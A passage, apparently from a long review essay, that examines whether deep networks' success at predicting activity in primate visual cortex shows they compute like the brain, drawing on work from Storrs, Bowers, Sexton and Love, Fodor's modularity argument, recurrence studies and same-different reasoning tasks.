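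Adversarial training has improved the match on several tests. Mineault reports that Muzellec and Kar found it makes a network's units easier to predict from IT. It also makes metamers more recognisable, and it produced the network that agreed best with people in ClickMe. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) adds evidence from very small image changes, chosen to shift a model's predicted neural response as much as possible. Unlike standard networks, adversarially robust networks were sensitive to directions of change similar to those the brain is sensitive to. Standard networks therefore probably depend on fragile features that brains do not use. But people still could not recognise many of the metamers made from adversarially trained networks.

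The gap does depend partly on training, but nothing tried so far has closed it, and the changes that narrow it most do not come from making networks larger and more accurate. The first step of the argument from sensory cortex to general intelligence therefore holds only for part of what a network represents, and further progress in machine vision may not extend it to the rest.

A network could also have the right representation but have learned it differently from the brain, and better training data would not remove that difference. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues looked in brain activity for signs of the gradients that backpropagation uses to adjust a network. The order and location of the signals they found did not fit a biologically plausible form of backpropagation. They conclude that networks and brains may learn similar content, but probably by fundamentally different mechanisms.

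Linsley and colleagues propose training large networks on visual input closer to an animal's own experience, such as continuous views of objects from a moving viewpoint, instead of unrelated photographs. Smaller experiments of this kind have had mixed results. Linsley and colleagues think that simulated environments can now supply enough material to try it at the scale of today's best networks.

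## What a good prediction of brain activity explains

Networks with little in common often predict activity in the cortex about equally well. This is evidence against the second step of the argument from sensory cortex to general intelligence, which is to infer from a network's success at predicting this activity that it computes as the cortex does. If that inference were right, networks that work in different ways should differ clearly in how well they predict the cortex, and the best predictor would be the best theory of it.

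### Different networks, similar scores

Storrs and colleagues compared nine convolutional networks with between 8 and 201 layers and between 1.2 million and 138 million weights. The least accurate left the right category out of its top five guesses for 20.9% of ImageNet pictures, and the most accurate for 4.9%. After the researchers trained the networks and reweighted their features to fit human inferior temporal cortex, the networks explained 48% of the explainable variance on average, and the differences between them were no larger than the normal variation between people. Neither depth nor accuracy was significantly related to how much variance a network explained, though nine networks are too few to rule out a moderate relation.

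The networks differed more before the reweighting. MobileNet scored lowest of the nine with random weights and no fitting, and highest after training and fitting. Fitting therefore removes much of the difference between networks, and every encoding model involves fitting. Storrs and colleagues conclude that what the networks share matters more than how they differ. The networks all pass an image through many layers of nonlinear filters, each covering a small part of it. This is a finding about vision, but a very large family of theories is consistent with it.

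The pattern extends beyond convolutional networks. Höfling and colleagues compared 47 networks and counted one as effectively equivalent to the best if its average score fell within the 95% confidence interval of the best score. In most visual areas, several networks qualified. The top scorers included V-JEPA 2, which learned to fill in hidden parts of videos; CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions; and VGGT, which works out the three-dimensional layout of a scene.

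Even a very crude training task can be enough to produce human-aligned representations. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) recorded how an already trained network, such as CLIP, responded to the ImageNet pictures. They found the direction along which those responses varied most and split the pictures at the median, which gave two classes. Each further direction doubled the number of classes, so *n* splits gave 2ⁿ. They then trained new networks from scratch on only these labels. With eight classes, a label carries three bits of information, compared with about ten for one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

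The eight-class networks matched IT in two macaques and the ventral stream in eight people at least as well as the same architecture trained on 1,000 categories. The human result held for two newer convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Mehta and Bonner also compared networks with 4.7 million judgements in which people picked the odd one out of three objects. An eight-class network matched these judgements better than any other kind of network they tested, including CLIP itself.

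The labels came from a network that had already learned a lot about images, so they might have carried some of that information. Mehta and Bonner therefore also defined eight classes by hand, using three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A network trained on these classes matched the ventral stream as well as the 1,000-category network did. But networks trained on classes derived from raw pixel values, which mostly reflect brightness and contrast, matched IT less well than an untrained network did.

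The training task clearly matters, then, but not in the way the 2014 results suggested. According to Yamins, networks come to resemble IT because they have to solve the same hard problem of recognising objects. Yet a network that sorts photographs into eight categories has solved a much easier problem, and it matches IT just as well. This may be partly because RSA gives a lot of weight to broad divisions such as living and non-living, but encoding models showed a similar trend, so the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that people recognise far more than eight kinds of thing, and that learning to do so must require something more.

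### How a network can predict what it does not compute

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) uses an example from Guest and Martin to show why prediction is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. A digital clock perfectly predicts the position of the hands on a mechanical clock, although one contains a circuit and the other gears. The clocks agree because both track the time. A network and a brain area may likewise agree because both respond to features of the pictures, but these need not be the same features.

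Suppose that a neuron's response depends only on an object's shape, *s*, and that a network unit's output depends only on surface texture, *t*. In photographs the two go together, since things shaped like cats are nearly always covered in fur. If *s* and *t* have a correlation of *ρ* across the pictures, the best linear prediction of the neuron from the unit has

share of variance explained = *ρ*²

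With *ρ* at 0.9, the unit explains 81% of the neuron's variance without responding to shape at all. Testing the prediction on new photographs would not reveal the problem, because shape and texture are correlated in those too. Only pictures that separate the two would reveal it, such as a cat with elephant skin.

Bowers and colleagues describe simulations by Dujmović and colleagues, who took object pictures from a widely used monkey experiment and added a small patch of pixels whose position indicated the object's category. Networks trained on these pictures learned to classify by the patch. For some arrangements of the patches, their RSA scores with macaque IT equalled those of networks trained on ImageNet and then on the unaltered pictures. The researchers already had the IT data when they chose the arrangements, so the result shows that a misleading match is possible but not how often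 one occurs.

A network can also predict brain activity well simply because it has a large variety of features. Elmoznino and Bonner, cited by Bowers and colleagues, found that networks whose activity varies along more independent dimensions better predict activity in visual cortex, regardless of how the networks were trained or how deep the layer was.

The experiments that used AlexNet to drive V4 neurons are less open to this objection. But even a perfect account of which images excite a neuron would not show how the brain produces the response, just as a printed multiplication table can list the same products as a calculator without showing how the calculator computes them.

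### Experiments from the psychology of vision

Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers have relied on the wrong kind of test. In most comparisons, researchers show a network and a brain a varied set of pictures and compute one overall score. Psychologists usually change one property of a picture at a time and measure the effect, which can reveal the property that people depend on. The networks available in 2022 did badly on tests of this kind.

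| Change to the picture | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| A cat's shape with an elephant's skin | See a cat | Mostly answer "elephant" |
| A silhouette with a jagged outline, or with its parts rearranged | Find rearranged parts harder | Find a jagged outline harder |
| One line of a simple figure moved from above another line to below it | Rarely mistake it for the original | Often mistake it for the original |
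| More squares added beside a square that surrounds two slightly offset lines | See the offset more easily | Show no such improvement |

The first three results suggest that people recognise objects by their overall shape and the arrangement of their parts, whereas the networks relied more on texture and local detail. Training can make a network rely more on shape, but the change may not last. In one experiment that Bowers and colleagues describe, a network that had learned to rely on shape went back to other cues when it learned new objects, even though the researchers had frozen 49 of its 50 layers.

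Controlled tests of this kind can also contradict a high score for human-like behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues measured whether people and networks make mistakes on the same individual pictures, using

*κ* = (*c* − *c*₀) / (1 − *c*₀)

Here *c* is the share of pictures on which a person and a network are both right or both wrong, and *c*₀ is the share expected by chance. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 68% of pictures, and *κ* is zero. If they agree on 84%, *κ* is 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues found values near zero for a range of networks, including CORnet-S, which had one of the highest behavioural scores on Brain-Score. Later, networks trained on much larger datasets did better, but the top ten on Brain-Score still reached only 0.17 for pictures reduced to their edges.

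Bowers and colleagues also doubt the premise that evolution optimised the visual system to classify objects. Animals also use vision to grasp things, find their way and judge how objects relate to one another, and selection acted on different abilities at different times. An older model called JIM represents an object as a set of parts and the relations between them. It reproduces people's sensitivity to these relations, but it can process only simple line drawings, so it can't be tested on Brain-Score.

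### The commentators' replies

The article appeared in a journal that invites other researchers to comment. Many commentators accepted that current networks failed a lot of psychological tests, but they disagreed about what this implied. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues quote and answer them in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*.

Several commentators thought the failures belonged to particular networks trained on ImageNet, and that other data, tasks or architectures might remove them. Wichmann and colleagues pointed to a transformer trained on four billion images whose behaviour was much closer to people's. Others criticised the alternative models. Spratling said a model of vision must at least be able to process images, and Love and Mok compared the older models to toys that solve toy problems. Summerfield and Thompson complained that such models are narrow, because one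 that explains why neighbouring objects make a target hard to see typically can't explain how the brain fills in missing parts of a scene. DiCarlo and colleagues said the critics had offered nothing better. Golan and colleagues wanted both kinds of test, since a controlled experiment can miss the difficulty of seeing in realistic conditions.

In their response, Bowers and colleagues deny that they want to abandon deep networks. They recommend retraining and redesigning them as one of four approaches, and are building a public set of controlled tests, MindSet, to help with this. They reject the requirement that a model handle photographs, because a model that can't may still explain how people see. They note that the networks explained neither of the two effects Summerfield and Thompson mentioned. They do concede some successes. For example, networks trained without labels reproduced human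 illusions about how glossy a surface looks, while networks trained with labels did not.

The critics have the stronger case on whether good prediction implies shared computation. None of the replies they quote explains how a single overall score could rule out the kind of coincidence that Dujmović and colleagues constructed. The psychological findings are less decisive about sensory cortex, because they concern what people report after their whole brain has processed a picture, often with time for signals to travel back from later areas. A network could fail to reproduce some of these findings and still be a reasonable model of the first pass from V1 to IT. The results for larger networks also suggest that some of the failures were temporary.

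### Feeding brain activity into a network

Researchers have since devised stricter tests of whether a network and a brain area do the same job. Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, reasoned that if a layer really corresponds to a brain area, activity from that area should be able to replace the layer's own. They recorded a layer's response to a set of pictures and fitted a linear translation from brain activity:

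*ẑ* = *W* *y* + *c*

Here *y* is the brain's response to a picture, *ẑ* is the translated activity, and *W* and *c* are fitted values. For new pictures, *ẑ* replaced the layer's output in the network, VGG-16, which received no image. The remaining layers then produced an answer from *ẑ*.

Sexton and Love fed fMRI activity from two studies of people into the network's layers. Activity from every visual area led the network to the right category more often than chance, but even activity from V1 worked best when it entered one of the late layers. Recordings from V4 and IT in monkeys gave the same result. By contrast, the usual comparison pairs early areas with early layers and late areas with late ones, as it did when Sexton and Love applied it to the monkey data.

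Sexton and Love explain the conflict by feedback. Most of the activity in an early area may reflect simple features of the image, while a small part reflects information about the object's category that has come back from later areas. The timing of the monkeys' responses fits this. Sexton and Love tested whether past activity in either V4 or IT helped to predict later activity in the other. The influence ran first from V4 to IT for overall firing, but first from IT to V4 for the part of the activity that could drive the network's answer. If they are right, feedback plays an important part in how the brain recognises objects, and the match between successive layers and successive areas does not show it.

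However, the substitution worked poorly in absolute terms. Bowers and colleagues point out that the network's accuracy fell from about 80% to below 10% in one experiment and from about 58% to below 2% in the other. Guessing among 1,000 categories would be right 0.1% of the time, so figures like these can be above chance and still very low. Noise in the scans must account for some of the loss. Bowers and colleagues also object that the translation could turn signals about shape into signals about texture, for the same reason that a regression can do the reverse. The test shows that brain activity contains information the network can use, but not that the brain and the network use it in the same way.

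### Comparing patterns across areas

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model should count as brain-like only if its internal activity is at least as close to a brain's as one brain's is to another's. Höfling and colleagues found with their films that many networks already meet this standard when compared using a linear fit, so they added a further requirement.

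Any visual area resembles some other areas more than others. V4 in one person, for instance, may predict V4 in another person best, its neighbours fairly well and V1 less well. Höfling and colleagues call this profile an alignment pattern:

*α* = (*m*₁, *m*₂, …, *m*ₙ)

Here *m*ᵢ is the alignment score with area *i* of another person's brain. They compute the same list for a network layer and then correlate the two lists. In this invented example, both layers score 0.5 on V4:

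| Compared with a second person's | V1 | V2 | V4 | IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 of the first person | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Layer of network A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Layer of network B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Network A's pattern has a correlation of 0.96 with the brain's, while network B's has a correlation of zero. Layer B predicts V4 about as well as it predicts V1 and V2, so its V4 score isn't evidence that it performs V4's specific function.

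In the real data, from 19 visual areas, the patterns were very stable from one person to another. Even top-ranked networks often failed to reproduce them, and networks with equivalent scores on a single area had very different patterns. The analysis relied mainly on RSA. Like any test based on correlation, it can't establish that a network that passes computes the way the brain does. But it can rule out networks that would pass on the usual score, so it is a more useful test of the inference.

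### Setting a neuron's firing rate

A third approach tests predictions by intervention. Bashivan and colleagues had used a network mainly to make V4 neurons fire as fast as possible. Prince, Wang and colleagues sought finer control in an experiment that the Kempner Institute described in October 2026. They used leading networks to create series of images. Each series was meant to drive a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex to 11 different firing rates, some within the neuron's normal range and others far beyond it.

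This test is demanding because the network must predict the absolute size of a response, which a correlation ignores. To drive a neuron to rates it never shows for ordinary pictures, the network must also make correct predictions about images unlike any in the data used for fitting. Because the test separated networks with equal prediction scores, the networks must have differed in what they implied about the neurons in ways those scores didn't measure. A network could still pass the test and produce a neuron's response by different steps from the brain's.

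### Convergence on one representation

These networks may score similarly because they are all learning the same thing. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, networks trained on small or narrow datasets each miss different things. As the data grow larger and more varied, fewer ways of organising them work, so capable networks end up with roughly the same one. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. Here the appearances are pictures, sounds and sentences, and the reality is the world that produces them all, so a good enough model of any of them becomes a model of that world.

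Mineault supports the hypothesis by citing a demonstration that researchers can align the representations of a network trained only on text with those of one trained only on images, without using any matched pairs of text and images. Huh and colleagues extend the hypothesis to visual cortex, based on the network studies of 2014.

If they are right, the match between networks and cortex is real, but we can learn little from it about how either works. Convolutional networks, transformers and brains would arrive at similar representations because of the world's structure, much as surveyors with different instruments draw similar maps of one coast. We could not then infer that a network computes the way the brain does, even if it predicted the activity of every neuron perfectly. Someone who expects general intelligence from deep networks could still welcome the hypothesis, since it implies that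 a machine can learn what the brain knows about the visible world without copying the brain. But that is a different argument, and it depends on the data and the network's capacity rather than on neuroscience.

The prospect is less welcome to neuroscientists. Mineault quotes his collaborator Shahab Bakhtiari, who describes something like a depression among researchers who study the brain's algorithms. They take progress in AI to suggest that a large enough system, with enough time to search and a good method, will solve hard problems regardless of its details. If networks will come to resemble the brain anyway, it would make sense to wait for better networks.

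The hypothesis has many critics, and Mineault himself doubts that it holds exactly for the brain. His reasons include the plateau in prediction scores, the extra dimensions in networks, and the way variation in V1 responses is spread across dimensions. Work on mice suggests that the brain spreads this variation over nearly as many dimensions as it can without tiny changes in the image causing abrupt changes in the responses. Concentrating it in fewer dimensions would reduce how much information the responses can carry. Mineault thinks that networks distribute the variation differently.

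Mehta and Bonner trained all their networks on the same photographs, but the networks given pixel-based labels did not come to resemble IT. Exposure to the same world is therefore not enough to produce the resemblance, at least in networks of this size. The task also matters, and the convergence may partly reflect the fairly narrow range of tasks that engineers give their networks.

The evidence better fits a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which capable networks and visual cortex share a core of representations that reflects broad structure in the world but differ outside that core. We would then expect different systems to get similar scores, because the shared core accounts for much of each score.

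### Prediction and understanding

Neuroscientists disagree about how much a successful prediction is worth if it doesn't reveal the mechanism. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that researchers are divided over whether foundation models that predict brain responses will help explain how brains work. Foundation models are large networks trained on broad collections of data. A debate between Brunton and Mineault in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in November 2026 prompted the article.

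Mineault starts from the assumption that capable systems tend to reach similar representations. If they do, agreement between a network and a brain is unsurprising, and we learn little from it. The remaining differences are more informative, because they may reveal what is particular to the brain, such as its wiring or the limits on its energy and size. On this view, better predictive models help neuroscience by making those differences easier to see.

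Others think that the field risks mistaking prediction for progress. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* (Zador, 2026) compares the situation to astronomy before Copernicus. For more than a thousand years, astronomers predicted the positions of the planets with epicycles, circles whose centres moved along other circles. The predictions were useful, but the account of how the planets moved was wrong. Adding more circles could improve the fit without making the account more accurate, just as adding features to a regression can raise its score.

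Höfling and colleagues suggest separating a network's use as a tool from its use as a claim about how visual cortex computes. A researcher who only wants a tool, perhaps to pick the most informative images for an experiment, needs a network that predicts well, and the usual scores may be enough to choose one. The claim about visual cortex needs stronger evidence, including tests that it could fail.

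Networks have one advantage over epicycles: researchers can change them one part at a time. Mehta and Bonner learned something about IT by keeping the pictures and the architecture fixed and varying only the labels. The work on gloss compared two kinds of training. In both cases the explanation came from comparing networks, and a high score for any one of them would not have provided it.

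## What perception leaves out of cognition

The third step of the argument from sensory cortex to general intelligence is that the rest of thought works the way sensory cortex does. Even a perfect network model of the ventral stream would not establish this, because forming beliefs and choosing actions may be a different kind of task from recognising objects. Jerry Fodor gave the best-known argument for such a difference in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*.

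### Fodor's argument

Fodor divided the mind into input systems and central systems. Input systems, which include vision, hearing and sentence parsing, turn sensory signals into a description of the world. Central systems use such descriptions to decide what to believe and do.

Fodor thought input systems are modules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine marks of a module in his sense, including speed, automatic operation and a narrow subject matter. The most important is encapsulation, which means a system can use only its input and the information it stores itself. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. The lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, so the visual system seems to have no access to what the person now believes.

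Encapsulation makes a system easier to model, because a researcher can study it in isolation and expect it to behave much as it does in ordinary life. The experiments on core object recognition rely on this. The model takes in a picture and outputs a category, and it needs no information about the monkey's other beliefs.

Fodor argued that central systems are different:

1. Central systems form and revise beliefs.
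2. Forming beliefs is an isotropic and Quinean process.
3. An encapsulated system cannot carry out such a process.
4. Central systems are therefore not encapsulated.
5. Modules are encapsulated.
6. Central systems are therefore not modules.

"Isotropic" means that anything a person knows could turn out to be relevant to any belief. In Fodor's example, botany could in principle constrain astronomy if someone found a way to connect them. Similarly, if a woman wonders why her street is so quiet, the reason may be a football final, a burst water main or a religious holiday, and nobody could list in advance every fact that might be relevant.

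"Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, means that how well a belief is supported depends on properties of the whole body of beliefs, such as its simplicity. Suppose two theories of a burglary fit every clue, but one requires three witnesses to have lied independently. A detective will prefer the other theory because it makes the whole story simpler and disturbs fewer of her existing beliefs.

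Fodor expected cognitive science to make progress with input systems and very little with central ones. On his account, a computation depends only on the parts of a representation and how they are arranged, whereas central cognition depends partly on simplicity, which is a property of a whole set of beliefs. If he was right, success in modeling sensory cortex tells us little about the rest of the mind, because sensory cortex was always going to be the easiest part to model.

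### Objections to Fodor

Some critics reply that perception is less isolated than Fodor claimed. In the McGurk effect, people who hear "ba" while watching a mouth say "ga" often hear "da". Fodor could answer that speech perception is a single module that takes in both sound and sight. This answer works less well for the double flash illusion, in which one flash accompanied by two beeps looks like two flashes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no single specialised system plausibly combines those signals.

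Context affects hearing too. When a cough replaces the first sound of a word ending in "eel", people hear "wheel" if the sentence goes on to mention an axle and "peel" if it mentions an orange. Other experiments suggest that beliefs and desires change what people see, for example by making a desirable object look closer. But they may change people's judgement rather than their vision. In one study, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of its distance than people who had thrown a light one did. The difference disappeared in a follow-up study that told people to report only how far away the target looked.

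These findings weaken the claim that input systems are isolated from the rest of the mind, but most of the contrast between perception and cognition remains. Vision may use sounds and the context of a scene without being able to use everything a person knows.

Other critics, including Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers, argue that reasoning is modular too, and that the whole mind consists of specialised systems, including those for planning and decision making. Carruthers argues that no system could consult everything a person knows in a reasonable time, so every system must lack access to some of it. Richard Samuels replied that a system can have access to all of its information without searching all of it, much as a reader can use a library without opening every book. Carruthers also has to weaken the definition of a module to include systems that use some outside information. Central systems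 might be modules in that sense, but Fodor's argument was about modules that use no outside information.

Wilson (2004), in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, disputes the second premise. Fodor supported it mainly by comparing everyday belief with how scientists confirm theories, and used few studies of how people reason. Even if a rational person should prefer simpler theories, it does not follow that people's minds work that way, since people have limited time and memory and may only approximate the norm. Wilson also denies that computation is local in Fodor's sense, because a symbol's role depends on the system that contains it.

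Wilson is right that the evidence for the premise was thin. But the argument requires only that people draw on far more than a fixed, limited store of information when they form beliefs, which is hard to deny. It does not require everyday thought to be as wide-ranging as science.

Fodor's argument is weaker as a prediction about machines. He was pessimistic about explaining central systems, but engineers can build a network without being able to explain it. Gradient descent requires data and an objective, but not a list of the facts that might be relevant to each belief. The argument therefore gives little reason to think that trained networks cannot reason, though it is still a good reason not to infer how thought works from how vision works.

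### More than a glance

The networks in the previous comparisons model only a small part of vision. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* defines core object recognition as the object recognition an animal does between two eye movements, which occur every 200 to 250 milliseconds, and calls it a subproblem of vision.

Even this subproblem may need more than the single pass from V1 to IT that DiCarlo and colleagues took as their working hypothesis. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* reports that every forward connection in the ventral stream comes with one or more sideways or backward connections. Most networks that neuroscientists compare with the brain lack these recurrent connections.

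Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*, looked for pictures that needed recurrent processing. They showed 1,320 pictures to 88 people and two monkeys, who then chose which of two objects they had seen. AlexNet did the same task. The researchers scored each picture with a standard measure of how well an observer tells two things apart:

*d*′ = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

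*H* is the rate at which the observer reports an object when it is present, and *F* is the rate when it is absent. *Z* converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. Guessing gives a *d*′ of zero, and larger values mean better discrimination.

On 266 "challenge" pictures, the monkeys' score was at least 1.5 higher than AlexNet's. On 149 "control" pictures, both did well, with similar scores. The researchers then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' IT and measured when a simple classifier could identify the object from the recordings as accurately as the monkeys did. This took about 115 milliseconds for the control pictures and 145 for the challenge pictures.

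The neurons began to respond to both kinds of picture equally early, so the challenge pictures did not simply take longer to reach IT. The delay also appeared when the monkeys only looked at the pictures, which suggests that the extra processing is automatic.

AlexNet predicted 44% of the explainable variance in IT between 90 and 110 milliseconds after a picture appeared, but less than 20% later in the response. Much deeper networks and a network with recurrent connections predicted the late responses better. The usual scores for IT average over a period that includes the early response, which networks predict fairly well, and part of the later one, which they predict badly.

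Kar and colleagues also showed people a scrambled pattern immediately after each picture, which is thought to interrupt recurrent processing. When the pictures lasted 67 milliseconds, the pattern impaired recognition of the challenge pictures more than the others. At 267 milliseconds, the difference disappeared. Recurrence is the simplest explanation for all these results, but the researchers did not switch off any recurrent connections, so the evidence is indirect. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, an EEG and fMRI study of people, supports the same explanation. It found that recurrent activity changed representations first in early visual cortex and then in an area that responds to objects.

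The success of the deeper networks has a mathematical explanation. A recurrent layer applies the same weights *W* again and again to its own activity *h*:

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*W* *h*ₜ)

Kreiman and Serre, in *Beyond the feedforward sweep*, point out that *N* steps of a recurrent network are equivalent to a feedforward network of *N* + 1 layers with identical weights. A deep enough feedforward network can therefore do anything a recurrent one does in a fixed number of steps. But a recurrent network can take more steps when a problem is harder, and it needs fewer units and less wiring, which matters because space in the skull is limited.

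### Vision beyond naming objects

People use vision for much more than naming things. They judge which of two keys will fit a lock, follow a road on a map, or look for a friend in a crowd. The vision scientist Shimon Ullman proposed that the brain performs such tasks by combining simple operations, which he called visual routines, such as tracing a line or shifting attention. Pigeons classify shapes well, but Kreiman and Serre report that they essentially cannot learn a general way to judge whether something lies inside or outside a closed curve.

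In a test called Pathfinder, a network must decide whether a line connects two marks in a cluttered image. Feedforward networks needed more layers as the line got longer. A recurrent network with a single layer outperformed all of them, including some with hundreds of times as many weights. Following a line takes a series of small steps, and a recurrent network can reuse the same weights for each one.

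Searching for an object also requires memory and a goal. In one experiment that Kreiman and Serre describe, monkeys saw a target and then had to find it among other objects. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, kept information about the target while the monkey waited, and passed it to an area that directs the eyes. When the researchers inactivated part of the frontal cortex, the monkeys became much worse at finding the target. The ventral stream recognised the objects, but other areas determined which one mattered and where to look next.

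### Feedback from one sense to another

Feedback connections also run between the senses, for example from hearing to vision. Their signals mostly adjust how strongly a neuron responds to its forward input. Tugsbayar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences*, built this into networks with four visual and three auditory areas. In simplified form, the activity of a unit is

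*y* = *a* · *m*

where *a* is the response to forward input and *m* is a factor of at least 1 that depends on feedback. Feedback can therefore amplify a response but cannot produce one by itself.

The researchers connected one network the way anatomy suggests the human brain is connected, with visual areas sending feedforward input to auditory areas and receiving feedback from them. They reversed these roles in a second network and assigned them at random in three others. All the networks learned to use a matching sound to identify ambiguous images, and to ignore a misleading sound when the image was clear.

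The researchers then gave the networks an ambiguous image with a sound that did not match it. The brain-like network favoured the image from the start of training, while the others learned to do so. It also continued to favour vision when the researchers trained it to identify sounds, much as people tend to rely on their eyes. All the networks learned equally well from clear images alone, so the preference did not come from better vision.

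This shows that feedback can affect which evidence a system relies on, but it gives weaker support to the claim that networks need feedback to perform well. When the researchers made the feedback slightly more like forward input, networks with no feedback between areas were about as accurate as the brain-like one. They also did not test whether feedback improves the match with recorded brain activity. The journal's editors judged the evidence solid but thought it only partly supported a broad framework for predicting behaviour.

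### Recognising a chess position and choosing a move

A chess position shows how much is left to do after recognition. Suppose it is White's turn and the pieces stand as follows:

- White has a king on g1, a rook on d1, and pawns on f2, g2 and h2.
- Black has a king on g8, a rook on e8, a knight on d5, and pawns on f7, g7 and h6.

White's rook can take the knight, which no black piece defends. But that rook also guards White's back row. If it takes the knight, Black's rook checkmates on e1, because White's own pawns block the king's escape. White should first make room for the king, for instance by moving the h2 pawn to h3, even though Black can then save the knight.

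| What recognising the pieces supplies | What choosing a move also needs |
|---|---|
| The type and colour of each piece | How each type moves, and whose turn it is |
| The square each piece stands on | Which pieces attack, defend or block each other |
| The position as it is now | The positions that would follow each move and reply |
| | A goal, and a judgement that avoiding checkmate matters more than winning a knight |
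| | A memory of the moves already considered |

The left-hand column lists the kind of information that researchers can read from IT. Most of the right-hand column can't be seen in the picture. A player has to know the rules, imagine positions that are not on the board and compare them. A strong player may notice the danger to the back row at a glance, so experience can turn some of this work into something like perception. Chess programs do the same when they use a network trained to judge positions directly. But such a network learns from moves and the results of games, and training a network only to name the pieces would not lead it to learn which move is good.

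### Judging whether two shapes match

For some years, neural networks seemed bad at recognizing one of the simplest relations, whether two things are the same. Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, trained nine convolutional networks on 23 visual puzzles. In each puzzle, the network had to judge whether a drawing of simple closed curves obeyed a rule. The networks learned many of the spatial rules, such as whether the largest of three shapes lay between the other two. They did worse on every rule about whether shapes were the same, and on some of these they scored little better than chance.

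Some drawings might have been harder than others, so a further test used the same images for both kinds of question. Each image contained small square patterns of black and white cells. One network had to classify the patterns' arrangement as horizontal or vertical, and another had to detect whether any two patterns were identical. The networks learned the spatial task easily in every run. On the same-different task, more than half of the runs never got above chance when the images were more than 60 pixels wide, even after 20 million training images.

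The size of the patterns made almost no difference. This is surprising because a square of *m* by *m* cells can hold 2^(*m*²) different patterns, which is 512 when *m* is 3 and more than 500 trillion when *m* is 7. If the networks had been memorising individual patterns, larger patterns should have been much harder for them.

Ricci and colleagues suggest that the networks instead learned filters that subtract one part of the image from another. Identical patterns cancel out, but each filter works for only one distance and direction between them. For patterns of width *m* in an image of width *n*, the number of possible displacements without overlap is

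(2(*n* − *m*) + 1)² − (2*m* − 1)²

When *m* is 4, there are 12,720 displacements in an image 60 pixels wide and 124,560 in one 180 pixels wide. A network that needs a separate filter for each displacement would run out of capacity as the image grew, which is roughly what happened.

Animals learn to recognize sameness far more easily than the networks do. Newborn ducklings can learn it from a single example. People needed about six examples to learn to judge whether two shapes were mirror images, while the best of the nine networks was still not significantly above chance after a million. Ricci and colleagues concluded that the brain probably relies on attention and on grouping features into separate objects, both of which involve feedback. *Differential Involvement of EEG Oscillatory Components in Sameness versus Spatial-Relation Visual Reasoning* found that people's brain activity differs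 between judging sameness and judging spatial relations, and attributes the difference to working memory and attention, although EEG alone cannot establish that.

Later networks overcame much of the difficulty. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* describes work from 2019 in which deeper networks, already trained on ImageNet, passed 95% accuracy on four of the puzzles, including the one with mirror images, but needed 400,000 training images. *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* reports that deep ResNet networks exceeded 99% accuracy on the basic task of comparing two shapes, while AlexNet stayed at chance.

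However, high accuracy on drawings similar to the training images doesn't prove that a network has learned the general relation. Puebla and Bowers found in 2022 that convolutional networks did much worse when the test images looked very different from the training images. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of test on a wider range of networks. The best network was a vision transformer that had already learned to match pictures with captions. They trained it further on 6,400 images of pairs of squiggles, then tested it on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects. Its average accuracy was 97.8%. It also reached up to 90% on realistic images of three-dimensional objects, without any training on them.

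The result depended heavily on training. Networks that started with random weights stayed at chance on the squiggles. When the same transformer was trained on photographs or coloured shapes instead, it did well on both but was at chance on squiggles, probably because it had learned to compare colours and textures. Even with the best training data, one run in five did much worse than the others.

*Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) found that convolutional networks can also learn the relation through meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small tasks to get better at learning new ones. The failures of 2018 therefore did not reflect a permanent limit of deep networks, even convolutional ones. The task also does not require feedback, since the successful vision transformer has none. The brain may still use feedback, in which case it solves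 the task differently from the transformer.

More complex relations remained difficult for standard vision networks. *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning* (Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky, 2025) tested four networks on simplified versions of the picture puzzles in intelligence tests, in which the solver must work out what stays constant or changes across a row of images. The network that generalised best, and behaved most like people, was designed to find relations. A standard convolutional network and a standard vision transformer did less well. The comparison did not include large models trained on both pictures and language.

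### What researchers thought was missing

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, gave an influential list of what the networks of the mid-2010s lacked. They argued that recognising patterns is only part of intelligence, and that people also build models of the world, which they use to explain events, imagine alternatives and plan. The list had several parts:

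- an intuitive grasp of physics, such as the expectation that an unsupported object will fall
- an intuitive grasp of psychology, such as the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs
- compositionality, the ability to build new ideas by recombining familiar parts
- causal models, which represent how something came about as well as what it looks like
- learning to learn, so that experience with earlier tasks makes a new one quicker to master
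- fast approximate reasoning, and a combination of quick habits with slower planning

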